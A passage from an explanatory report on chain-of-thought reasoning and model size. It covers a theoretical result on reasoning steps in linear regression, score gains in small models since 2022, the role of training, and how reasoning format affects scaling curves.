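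In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, Takanami (2026) found a similar limit in a simplified mathematical model. The task is linear regression, and each reasoning step refines the previous estimate. Longer reasoning works best after enough pretraining and with enough examples in the prompt. When either is scarce, extra steps can amplify errors or stop helping. Because the model only corrects one estimate repeatedly, the result applies to language models only by analogy. It does match the 2022 finding that written steps could hurt weak models.

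### Written reasoning in smaller models since 2022

Small models have become much better at reasoning in written steps. Qwen3-8B solved 68% of Liu and Ran's two-operation problems with six-digit numbers this way. In 2022, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored 15.8% on MultiArith, and the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 2.8%. The tests differ, and there is no direct-answer score to compare with Qwen3-8B's 68%, so these figures show that written reasoning has improved but not how much writing out the steps helped.

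Training explains at least part of the improvement. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that mid-sized models often match or exceed far larger ones after specialised pretraining, careful data selection and reinforcement learning. It also describes models that learned through reinforcement learning to check their work and backtrack, without examples of written reasoning to copy. In Wang and colleagues' work, reinforcement learning on single steps also helped small models with whole chains.

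The threshold of around 100 billion parameters applies to particular models from 2022 and is not a minimum size for chain-of-thought. It probably fell in later models because training improved both the accuracy of individual steps and the ability to write them in a useful order. We cannot separate these causes by comparing an old large model with a new small one, or by plotting models from both periods on one curve.

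Size still matters among models trained to reason. *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) compared smaller and larger versions within two families of reasoning models, including Qwen3, and found that the larger versions consistently scored higher.

In *StyleBench* (2025), more demanding methods that explore several lines of reasoning helped mainly large models, and only on harder tasks such as competition mathematics. Small and medium models did no better with these methods than with simpler ones. A shorter format, in which the model writes only brief drafts of its steps, performed more consistently across sizes. The choice of format can therefore change where a scaling curve starts to rise and how steep it looks, even with the same models and problems.
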